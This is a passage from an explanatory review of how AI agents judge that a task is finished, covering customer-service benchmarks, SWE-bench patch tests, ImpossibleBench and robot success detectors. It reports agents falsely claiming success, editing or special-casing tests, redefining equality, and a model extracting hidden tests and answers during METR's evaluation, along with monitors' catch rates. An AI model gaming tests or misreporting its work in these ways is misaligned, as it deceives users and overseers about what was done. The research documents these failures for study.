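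The same seems to hold for the 0.95. When one model family was held out at a time, the test runs added up to 1,879, exactly the number of failed runs. The classifier therefore learned to tell agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which the status field already reveals. A user needs to tell false claims of success from true ones, but the 589 true claims in Advani's data seem to have been left out.

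The paper's practical comparison of the classifier with the best evaluator also needs correcting, because the two figures come from different mixes of runs. Advani reports that if a company reviews the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the evaluator finds 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, so the false successes it found made up 5% of all runs. Since these were 72% of the false successes, about 7% of runs were false successes. The same arithmetic for the evaluator, with 58% of flags correct, gives about 45%. At that rate, even a perfect detector that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix, and it still favours the classifier, at 0.83 against 0.64, at least in a domain for which the company has labelled examples.

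### Successes that broke the rules

A correct final database doesn't guarantee that the agent did the job properly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked at runs that tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had scored as successes. An agent can get a full score for reaching the right final state even if it invented a policy, misreported a price or skipped a required authorization along the way.

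Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read each transcript along with the company's policy and the correct solution. It made six yes-or-no judgements, including whether the agent's actions followed policy, whether its statements about policy and data were accurate, and whether it had done what it claimed to have done. A run kept its success only if it passed all six:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

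Here U is the benchmark's score and each I is 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation.

| Agent | Retail: original, then with all six checks | Airline: original, then with all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79%, 58% | 60%, 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61%, 27% | 48%, 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68%, 16% | 40%, 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a violation, depending on the model and setting. In retail, Mistral's original score is higher than Kimi's, but its score is lower once the checks apply. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar problem in tau2-bench, where 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained at least one procedural violation, though this is a small sample from an old model.

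All six checks count equally, so an otherwise successful run fails if the agent makes one inaccurate remark about policy, just as it does if the agent issues a forbidden refund. Whether such a run is "complete" depends on what the company wants. The original score is enough if the company only needs the right refund to reach the right card. If the agent must also check eligibility and tell the customer the truth, the database check covers only part of the criterion.

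The check on whether agents did what they claimed also helps with the question Advani leaves open. GPT-5 failed 21% of its retail runs, but the evaluator found a mismatch between claims and actions in only 1% of all of them. So at most about one in twenty of its failures involved a claimed action it hadn't carried out. The highest such limit is about one in three, for Mistral in the airline setting. Both limits are below the 45% to 47% that Advani counts as false successes, which suggests that in many of those false successes the agent did something wrong and described it accurately. The evidence is indirect because the models and benchmark version differ, and Cao and colleagues' evaluator may have missed some mismatches.

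When people reviewed the violations that this evaluator flagged, they confirmed about 89% to 95%, depending on the sample. This figure doesn't account for violations the evaluator missed, so it can't be compared directly with an AUROC. The evaluator's record still looks much better than that of Advani's evaluators, and a newer model and narrower questions may both have helped.

The manual review also found faults in the benchmark. Some task definitions omit legitimate solutions, so the benchmark can fail an agent that did the job acceptably. In other runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act, and some of those runs passed by accident. If tau2-bench shares the first fault, some of the success reports that Advani counted as false were accurate.

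### What developers report about newer models

Developers now test for false completion claims and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of misleading final messages in coding tasks, including false claims that the model had completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. In a second test, the model needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against it, so the ratios between the models are more informative than the rates themselves would be.

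OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. A monitor flagged mild misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI names overclaiming success as a typical mild case, but the totals include other kinds of misbehaviour. The news site Forkast describes a case from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in which Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the previous model, GPT-5.5, falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples.

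Anthropic runs a slightly different evaluation, in which a model summarizes the record of a coding job that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that did not pass. Claude Opus 4.8 left the failures out 3.7% of the time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from May. For Claude Fable 5, which followed in June, Digital Applied (2026) gives a rate of 4.6% in its summary of that model's card, against 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. That is a very large improvement if the figures are right, but the evaluation only covers failures already in the record, so it would not detect an agent that never ran the tests.

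Anthropic's staff encountered that problem in practice. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same June card, Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, which is related to Fable 5 but more capable. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

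## Code-repair agents: passing tests as proof of completion

Unlike customer-service companies, programmers often have a ready-made way to check an agent's work. Most software projects have tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with what it should be. A coding agent or its harness can run these tests before the work ends.

A bad repair can pass if the tests miss the relevant case, as with the date filter. A badly written test can also fail a good repair. Researchers have measured both errors in detail, mostly on a benchmark called SWE-bench.

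### From bug report to "submit"

SWE-bench, published in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

One of these issues concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that creating the point (1, 2) with SymPy's automatic evaluation turned off raises the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even though neither coordinate is imaginary.

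*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) described an early agent for such tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo and had special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. It often began by writing and running a short script that should reproduce the bug. For the SymPy issue, it could use the lines in the user's report. It also searched for the code responsible. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternated between editing the code and running it. Once the script ran without the error, the agent had a reason to stop. It then called "submit", which turned its edits into a patch and closed the session.

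Each task had a $4 budget, and if the budget ran out, the harness submitted whatever edits existed. The agent solved 286 tasks, or 12.5%. Yang and colleagues report that the agent submitted before exhausting its budget on 93.0% of the tasks it solved, compared with 69.0% of all tasks. If both figures refer to the full benchmark, the agent itself submitted about 1,580 times, and only about one in six of those submissions was correct. Of the roughly 710 runs that used up their budget, about 20 contained a working repair that the agent had not submitted.

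Agents now solve far more of these tasks, but many still decide for themselves when to submit. *SWE-MILE* (2026) explains that Agentless, an exception, replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. The work ends when the sequence is complete, so the model doesn't decide when to submit.

Some harnesses add a step before they accept an agent's claim that it has finished. Terminus, the harness for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, never asks the user for input, according to Terminal-Bench (2025). In its successor, Terminus 2, when the model marks a task as complete, the harness shows it the current terminal output and a request for confirmation, with a warning that grading follows and no more corrections will be possible. The run ends only if the model repeats the claim. Later versions of SWE-agent can respond to the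 first "submit" with the patch and instructions to rerun the reproduction script if the code has changed since the last run, delete the script, restore any test files the agent altered, and submit again. These steps may catch a careless submission, but neither harness requires a passing test.

### Visible and hidden tests

After the agent submits a patch, SWE-bench applies it and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards, so they show whether the patch has broken something else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

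The scoring tests come from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent does not see them while it works. The agent can run the project's existing tests and any it writes itself, and only those tests can influence when it submits.

Someone using a coding tool at work usually has no hidden tests. If the user makes "all tests pass" the stopping condition, the agent can normally read those tests and often edit them.

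### A wrong patch that passes

The SymPy error comes from a safety check that rejects any coordinate `a` whose imaginary part, `im(a)`, is not zero. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an expression instead of reducing it to 0. Python treats that expression as true, so the check rejects the number 1 as imaginary.

An agent called CodeStory produced the first patch below, and SymPy's developers wrote the second. In this simplified version, `numbers` holds the numeric coordinates and `reject()` raises the error.

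```python
# CodeStory: skip the check when evaluation is off
if evaluate and any(im(a) for a in numbers):
    reject()

# Developers: reject only if an imaginary part is known to be nonzero
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in numbers):
    reject()
```

| Test with evaluation off | Correct result | CodeStory's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the point (1, 2) | Point created | Passes | Passes |
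| Create the point (i, 1) | Error | Fails, because it creates the point | Passes |

CodeStory's patch passed SWE-bench's tests, which did not expose the second case. A reproduction script copied from the issue would have missed it too, so an agent that stopped when its script ran cleanly would also have wrongly concluded that the bug was fixed.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu exposed this patch with PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests that give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' patch. The study covered all 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that software developers had screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

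SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran each project's other tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. Using PatchDiff, they then found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' version in at least one case.

A difference is not necessarily an error. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question, so some of these may have no right answer. They estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, counting every undecided patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%.

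Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 did what the issue asked but broke something else, as CodeStory's patch did, and six fixed the problem only for some inputs. Half of the 22 passed even the projects' full test suites.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also had a language model write extra tests and compared each agent's patch with the developers'. In one example, from the plotting library Seaborn, the task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in two columns, x and y. The original test has missing values in both columns. One agent's patch removes them from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length, so it passes that test but fails when only x has a missing value.

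Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. In the 26 that belong to SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong. This rate applies only to tasks with weak tests, so it can't be compared directly with the 11%. Some errors occurred because the program that reads results from the test logs sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test. With the new tests and a corrected log reader, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrongly accepted patches across SWE-bench Verified and a second subset, SWE-bench Lite.

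### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

A patch can fix the issue and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go in, because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

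The reviewers also saw 47 of the original human patches. They approved only 68% of these, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR uses this figure to allow for disagreement between reviewers:

adjusted approval rate = approval rate ÷ 0.68

For example, if maintainers approve a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

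Maintainers rejected half of the patches, far more than the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimate to be wrong, partly because maintainers apply a broader criterion. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the issue. Similarly, an agent in the airline case could reach the right final database and still break company policy.

The agents had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally would, so the study is a harsh test in that respect. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do better.

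### Tests that fail correct work

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may contain more faults. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

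In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't mention. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, read Python's type annotations. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start.

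In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, SymPy's developers had fixed three issues in one change, and the tests checked all three, but the agent was given a description of only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but still failed the tests. If an agent then says it has finished the task it was given, it is correct, but the benchmark counts its claim as a false success.

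METR's maintainers found fewer cases of valid patches failing the tests. They reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. But this sample was small and came from three projects, whereas OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with.

Models sometimes passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 completed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required, and roughly which version of the Django web framework had added it. The models OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A pass can therefore reflect what a model saw in training without showing that it could have worked out the repair.

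OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

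Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. Engineers named the second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the investigator agents.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks on this benchmark, which is more than the share of tasks that are sound. Even if such a model solved every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the lower count of 200, or 14.4% by the engineers' count. These passes are poor evidence of a finished repair, though some may be correct because the model guessed an unstated requirement.

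Terminal-Bench has had similar problems. Its tests check only the final state of the isolated system in which the agent works, according to Snorkel AI, a company that produces AI training data. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* reports that version 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had instructions that didn't match the tests, and others had budgets so tight that the harness could stop an agent before it finished a valid solution.

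### Satisfying the test and not the task

Most of the wrong patches described so far look like honest mistakes, but an agent that can read a test can also write code just to pass it. It is hard to measure how often this happens on ordinary tasks, because an honest repair and a shortcut can both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task.

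Zhong and colleagues altered tests from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value. For example, a test for a function that recognises prime numbers might require it to classify 7 as not prime. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so that f(2), for instance, must equal both 4 and 5. They discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the developers' original patch or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks of each type.

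Agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass only by violating the description or changing the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents took shortcuts. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Shortcuts were rarer on the smaller LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

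The models used four main methods:

- changing the test itself;
- recognising the test's input and returning the answer it expects;
- counting calls, so that the same input gives different answers at different times;
- redefining what "equal" means.

In one Django task, GPT-5 created an error code that compares as equal to any string, so it matched two contradictory expected values. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

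These rates don't measure how often models take shortcuts in normal work, where an honest solution usually exists. A pass also doesn't always mean that the model intended to cheat. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one wrong change as preserving "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. But all of these agents had explicit instructions to stop when a test was faulty, and many carried on until the test passed.

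Several changes reduced the problem:

| Change | Effect on shortcuts | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% | On SWE-bench, GPT-5 fell only from 66% to 54% |
| Hidden tests | Nearly eliminated successful shortcuts | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Read-only tests | Prevented agents from editing tests | Agents could still tailor code to them |
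| An option to stop and ask for a person | On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

The option to stop is the most relevant to how agents decide that they are finished. Without it, the harness prompted the agent for another attempt after each failure, so the agent could finish only by passing the tests. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can also drop a goal it believes to be impossible, which the harness did not allow without this option.

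Adding a second model as a monitor helped less on realistic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of shortcuts on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where a plausible explanation could mislead them.

### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish

All the models in Zhong and colleagues' study date from 2025, but the behaviour has continued in newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

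METR was trying to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

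| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. This is reasonable for measuring whether Sol did the task as instructed, but it may understate what Sol can do, because Sol might have been able to finish honestly where it took a shortcut. Counting runs with cheating as successes accepts test results that METR knows the agent got improperly. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

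### Better tests and what they cost

Despite these problems, tests remain the easiest check that doesn't depend on the agent's words. Rerunning an existing test after every edit takes little more than computing time, and a confident closing message can't change the result. A failed test also gives the agent something specific to fix. Wang and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten accepted patches were not demonstrably wrong. In Yang and colleagues' older experiment, only about one in six of the agent's own submissions passed the tests. The agents and tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but passing the tests clearly makes an agent's claim to have finished much more credible.

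The simplest improvement is to run all of a project's tests, since that alone exposed 68 wrong patches. This takes more computing time, and some tests fail at random. To identify the random failures, Wang and colleagues reran 20 times the tests whose results differed. They also set aside failures that concerned only formatting rules.

Adding test cases catches more errors. Yu and colleagues paid an average of $1.60 per task for a model to write them, or about $800 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Running the tests took 300 hours on cloud servers, and two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand. But both this method and PatchDiff need a correct patch for comparison. A new bug has no such patch, so a person or a model has to decide the correct result for each new test, and can misread the issue just as the repairing agent did.

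Making tests read-only is easy and prevents the crudest shortcut, which is editing the tests so that they pass. It can get in the way when the task changes what the program should do, because someone other than the agent then has to update the old tests.

Held-out tests offer better protection, but somebody has to write them and keep them away from the agent. They can't guide the agent while they stay hidden, and if the harness reports their results and allows another attempt, the agent can start fitting its code to them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments with visible tests, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate of shortcuts on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. One compromise is to let the agent use one set of tests while it works and keep a second set for a single check at the end. If the patch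 fails that check and the agent is told the result, the second set is no longer fully held out.

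## Robots with trained success detectors

After a robot opens its gripper to leave a cup on a shelf, its camera is often the only way to find out whether the cup is on the shelf or on the floor. Its joint sensors show only where the arm went, and it has no test suite to run or database to query. The robot can leave that judgement to the model that plans its actions, as the simulated household agents did, or use a success detector, a separate model that judges from images or video whether an attempt worked.

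### From "done" to "try again"

SayCan, a system from Google's robotics researchers, had no success detector. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes how it controls a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a library of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". SayCan gives each skill a score:

score = P(skill is the right next step) × P(robot can complete it from here)

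SayCan scores each skill using two probabilities. A language model computes the first from the user's request and the list of steps so far, and another model computes the second from the current scene. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, SayCan adds the skill's name to the list, and the process repeats until SayCan selects "done".

The list records which skills the robot tried, but not whether they worked. If the robot drops the sponge, the list still includes "pick up the sponge", and the language model continues from that entry. The second probability depends on the scene, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that it may not provide the feedback needed after a skill fails.

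In a practice kitchen, human raters approved SayCan's plan for 84% of 101 requests and the result for 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Most failures on the longest requests occurred because the language model chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought one object but not the second. A detector that checks individual steps wouldn't catch this, because the step the robot carried out had succeeded.

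*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) built on SayCan by adding a success detector's output to the plan. The detector receives the skill's name and two images, taken before and after the attempt, and outputs a probability of success. If the probability is below a threshold, the system writes "[success: no]" after the step. The language model reads this and can choose the same step again. In one of the examples that Huang and colleagues gave the model, the robot fails twice to pick up a bottle of water, succeeds on the third attempt and only then goes to the microwave.

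To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues added a second model, which takes the same images and picks the skill that best explains the change between them. The system accepts a step only if the first model's probability is high enough and the second model picks the skill the robot was attempting.

In 120 kitchen trials, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time without a trained success detector and 48.7% with one. The benefit was clearest when people deliberately disrupted the robot, with success on drawer tasks rising from 0% to 44.4%. Adding a list of visible objects raised the overall rate to 60.4%, but a person supplied that list, so this version wasn't fully automatic.

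The detector could not compensate for objects that the planner didn't know about. In one experiment, a robot arm had to finish stacking three blocks, one of which was hidden at the start. It succeeded in 20% of runs with a single look at the scene, 40% with a detector, and 100% with a detector and an updated list of objects, though each figure comes from only ten runs. In a simulated stacking task, where the robot could knock over its own tower, the success rate was 10% with feedback on the latest step and 26% when the system rechecked every subgoal after each step.

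### Success as a question about a video

A detector trained for one task and one camera may fail when either changes. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tried to make detectors more general by starting from Flamingo, a model already trained on a wide range of images and text. Their approach, SuccessVQA, turns success detection into visual question answering (VQA) by asking the model a yes-or-no question about a video.

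Du and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo to judge from video whether a robot had completed a task, such as inserting a gear. Human annotators watched each recording and marked when the gear was in place. Software then cut the recording into clips of about seven seconds and kept eight frames from each. Each clip came with a question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" The correct answer was "yes" if the gear was in place at the end of the clip and "no" otherwise. Fine-tuning adjusted the layers that handle images and left the language layers unchanged.

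A rule then combines the answers into a verdict on the whole attempt. For the gears, the attempt succeeds only if the first clip gets a "no" and the last gets a "yes", so a gear that was already in place doesn't count. For tasks in a simulated house, a "yes" in any clip is enough. That rule suits actions that leave no lasting trace, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, but it gives the detector many chances to be wrong. If each of ten clips has an independent 5% chance of a false "yes", the chance of at least one false "yes" is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A robot that queries a detector repeatedly and stops at the first "yes" has the same problem.

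The table compares the fine-tuned Flamingo with detectors that other teams had built for each setting. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The gear rows show the range across small, medium and large gears.

| Test | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated house, new attempts | 80.6% | 83.4% |
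| Simulated house, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Simulated house, new agents and tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Inserting gears, usual camera | 98.0–99.1% | 94.4–96.0% |
| Inserting gears, different camera | 50.9–78.0% | 89.7–91.0% |
| Inserting gears, extra objects in view | 71.8–88.8% | 90.6–96.1% |
| Removing gears, usual camera | 97.3–98.7% | 82.1–87.2% |
| Removing gears, different camera | 53.8–85.8% | 75.9–79.4% |
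| Removing gears, extra objects in view | 92.4–93.8% | 82.4–84.7% |

Flamingo coped much better with a new camera position, which reduced some of the purpose-built detectors to guessing. The results on new tasks are less impressive. An example is arranging objects in a square when the training tasks mentioned only shapes such as arcs and triangles. Flamingo beat the purpose-built detector here, but 59.3% is far too low for a robot to rely on. (Human raters reach about 88% in the simulated house, because they sometimes disagree.)

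Flamingo's accuracy on gear removal barely changed when extra objects appeared, but it remained 8 to 11 points below that of the purpose-built detectors. Du and colleagues suspect this is because the training data had five times as many examples of insertion as removal. The results for the usual camera also need some caution, because that test set included all the training episodes and only 2,076 new ones.

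The third setting was Ego4D, a collection of videos people recorded with wearable cameras while doing things like washing dishes or gardening. Flamingo scored 50% without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 99% on the training videos and 62% on new ones, so it needed examples from the setting and still didn't generalise well beyond them.

In these experiments the detector judged recordings, and Du and colleagues didn't use it to end a robot's run. They note that a model of this size takes a lot of computation to run, which makes live detection difficult. They also used the detector to choose which demonstrations a robot should learn from. A robot trained this way inserted the large gear in 30% of 100 trials, against 33% with the purpose-built detector, so Flamingo's lower accuracy made little difference in this test.

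### Scoring progress

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model, which scores a robot's attempts so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. The model uses a scale from 1 to 5 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means the task is complete. In simulated tests, robots learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure.

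Training such a model requires examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures from successful videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is changed to cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short to produce unfinished attempts. When they trained their smaller model without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

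They tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes whose scores a person had checked.

| Model | Average error, all episodes | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the base for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2, so even the best results leave much room for improvement. RoboArena, a set of 1,000 episodes, is probably the fairest comparison, because its failures occurred naturally and people scored them. RoboReward's advantage over its base model is much smaller on this set. GPT-5 mini's second place overall may overstate its ability, since Lee and colleagues used that model to filter the artificial examples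 before people checked them.

Average error is an imperfect guide to how well a model would decide when to stop. Mistaking a 1 for a 2 doesn't affect that decision, because the task is unfinished either way, but mistaking a 4 for a 5 can end the run too early.

Some errors were much larger. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to open a drawer but missed the handle and left the drawer shut. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It gave 2 to a robot that did open the drawer, and its description of that video ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. It also gave 5 to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding the toy above it.

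Errors in judging success affected what robots learned. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 test trials for each result. When a person judged success during training, the arm moved the monkey in 75% of trials and opened the drawer in 90%. With RoboReward 8B as the judge, the rates were 50% and 80%, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 they were 10% and 45%.

### Hidden objects, several cameras and live video

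A toy held just above a towel can look much like a toy resting on it, especially from overhead. A camera at the side could show the gap. Similarly, the robot's own arm may hide a cup from one camera but not from another. (Evaluators that judge software from screenshots can also miss what is out of view.)

Google DeepMind's later models address some of these problems. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) describe success detection as how a robot chooses between retrying a step and moving on. They report that version 1.6, from April, is better at combining views from different cameras, such as one overhead and one on the robot's wrist. In their example, it uses several cameras to determine whether a blue pen is in a black pen holder. Their single-view and multi-view tests used different examples, so the scores can't show how much an extra camera helps.

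Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed in July. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), its success detection works on video instead of still images, so it can catch slips and spills during an attempt. The model also estimates progress while the robot works. Hansen and Xu divided tasks into five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. The model placed video frames in the correct band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The figure doesn't show whether the wrong answers were usually one band off or several.

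A second test measures how accurately a model identifies the moment when something happens, such as when a robot should stop pouring coffee. ER 2 scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 30 millilitres a second, stopping that much too late would add about 29 millilitres, enough to overflow an espresso cup but perhaps not a large mug. These are the developer's own results. In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the announcement for the test procedures and scores.

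### Where to set the threshold

A detector that outputs a probability needs a threshold above which the robot treats a step as finished. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to put a cup on a shelf, and 80 succeed. With invented but plausible scores, the same detector might produce these errors:

| Threshold | Finished steps the robot repeats | Failed steps it moves on from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strict) | 24 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
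| 0.5 | 4 of 80 | 5 of 20 |
| 0.2 (loose) | 1 of 80 | 11 of 20 |

The strict setting catches nearly every failure, but the robot keeps taking cups off the shelf and putting them back. The loose setting avoids this, but the robot leaves more than half of the failed attempts uncorrected. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. The next table gives the total time lost over the 100 attempts.

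| Cost of each error | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless repeat 1 minute, missed failure 9 minutes | **33 minutes** | 49 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Both 1 minute | 25 minutes | **9 minutes** | 12 minutes |
| Needless repeat 4 minutes, missed failure 1 minute | 97 minutes | 21 minutes | **15 minutes** |

The first row might describe a robot that leaves the kitchen after each cup and has to come back if one has fallen. The last row might describe a shelf so crowded that reaching for a cup again often knocks over others, with a person nearby who can quickly correct a failure.

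The best threshold follows from comparing the two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the step succeeded, R the cost of a needless repeat and M the cost of a missed failure. Moving on has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, and repeating has an expected cost of pR. The robot should therefore move on when

p > M / (M + R)

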